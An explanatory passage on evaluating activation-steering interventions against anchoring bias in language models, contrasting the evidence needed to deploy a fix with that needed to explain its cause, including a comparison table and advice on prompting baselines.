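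Their point is correct, but knowing the mechanism is only one way to rule out such explanations. Researchers can also test the intervention in those other situations. If a fix works on thousands of varied prompts from actual use, a company can reasonably adopt it without knowing why it works.

Knowing the mechanism helps most where testing is difficult. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly after irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as replacing dollars with lira. Their best method checked whether the model still computed the quantities known to drive its correct answers, and it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The study only predicted errors, so it does not show that fixes aimed at a known mechanism last longer than other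 fixes.

The two goals require different evidence:

| Evidence | To deploy the intervention | To say what causes the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller effects of both high and low anchors | Needed | Needed |
| Answers at least as accurate, control answers intact | Needed | Needed to rule out damage as the explanation |
| No loss of general ability | Needed | Not needed if the loss cannot explain the result |
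| Success on the prompts that users write | Needed | Needed only if the claim covers them |
| Comparison with a simple prompt | Needed | Not needed |
| Comparison with random directions | Not needed | Needed |
| Mediation and restoration | Not needed | Needed |

A random vector that reduced anchoring without doing harm would be a good fix, but its success would not be evidence about what causes anchoring. An intervention could also show how anchors influence a model's estimates in English even if it ruined the model's French.

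To compare steering fairly with prompting, researchers should write several instructions, choose the best one on the same questions they use to choose the steering strength, and compare both methods on the same test questions by their average distance from the truth. For anchoring, they should also try having a model delete irrelevant sentences before it answers. If deleting the sentence about the wheel works as well as steering, there is little practical reason to steer, because deletion requires no access to activations and so would also work with commercial models.
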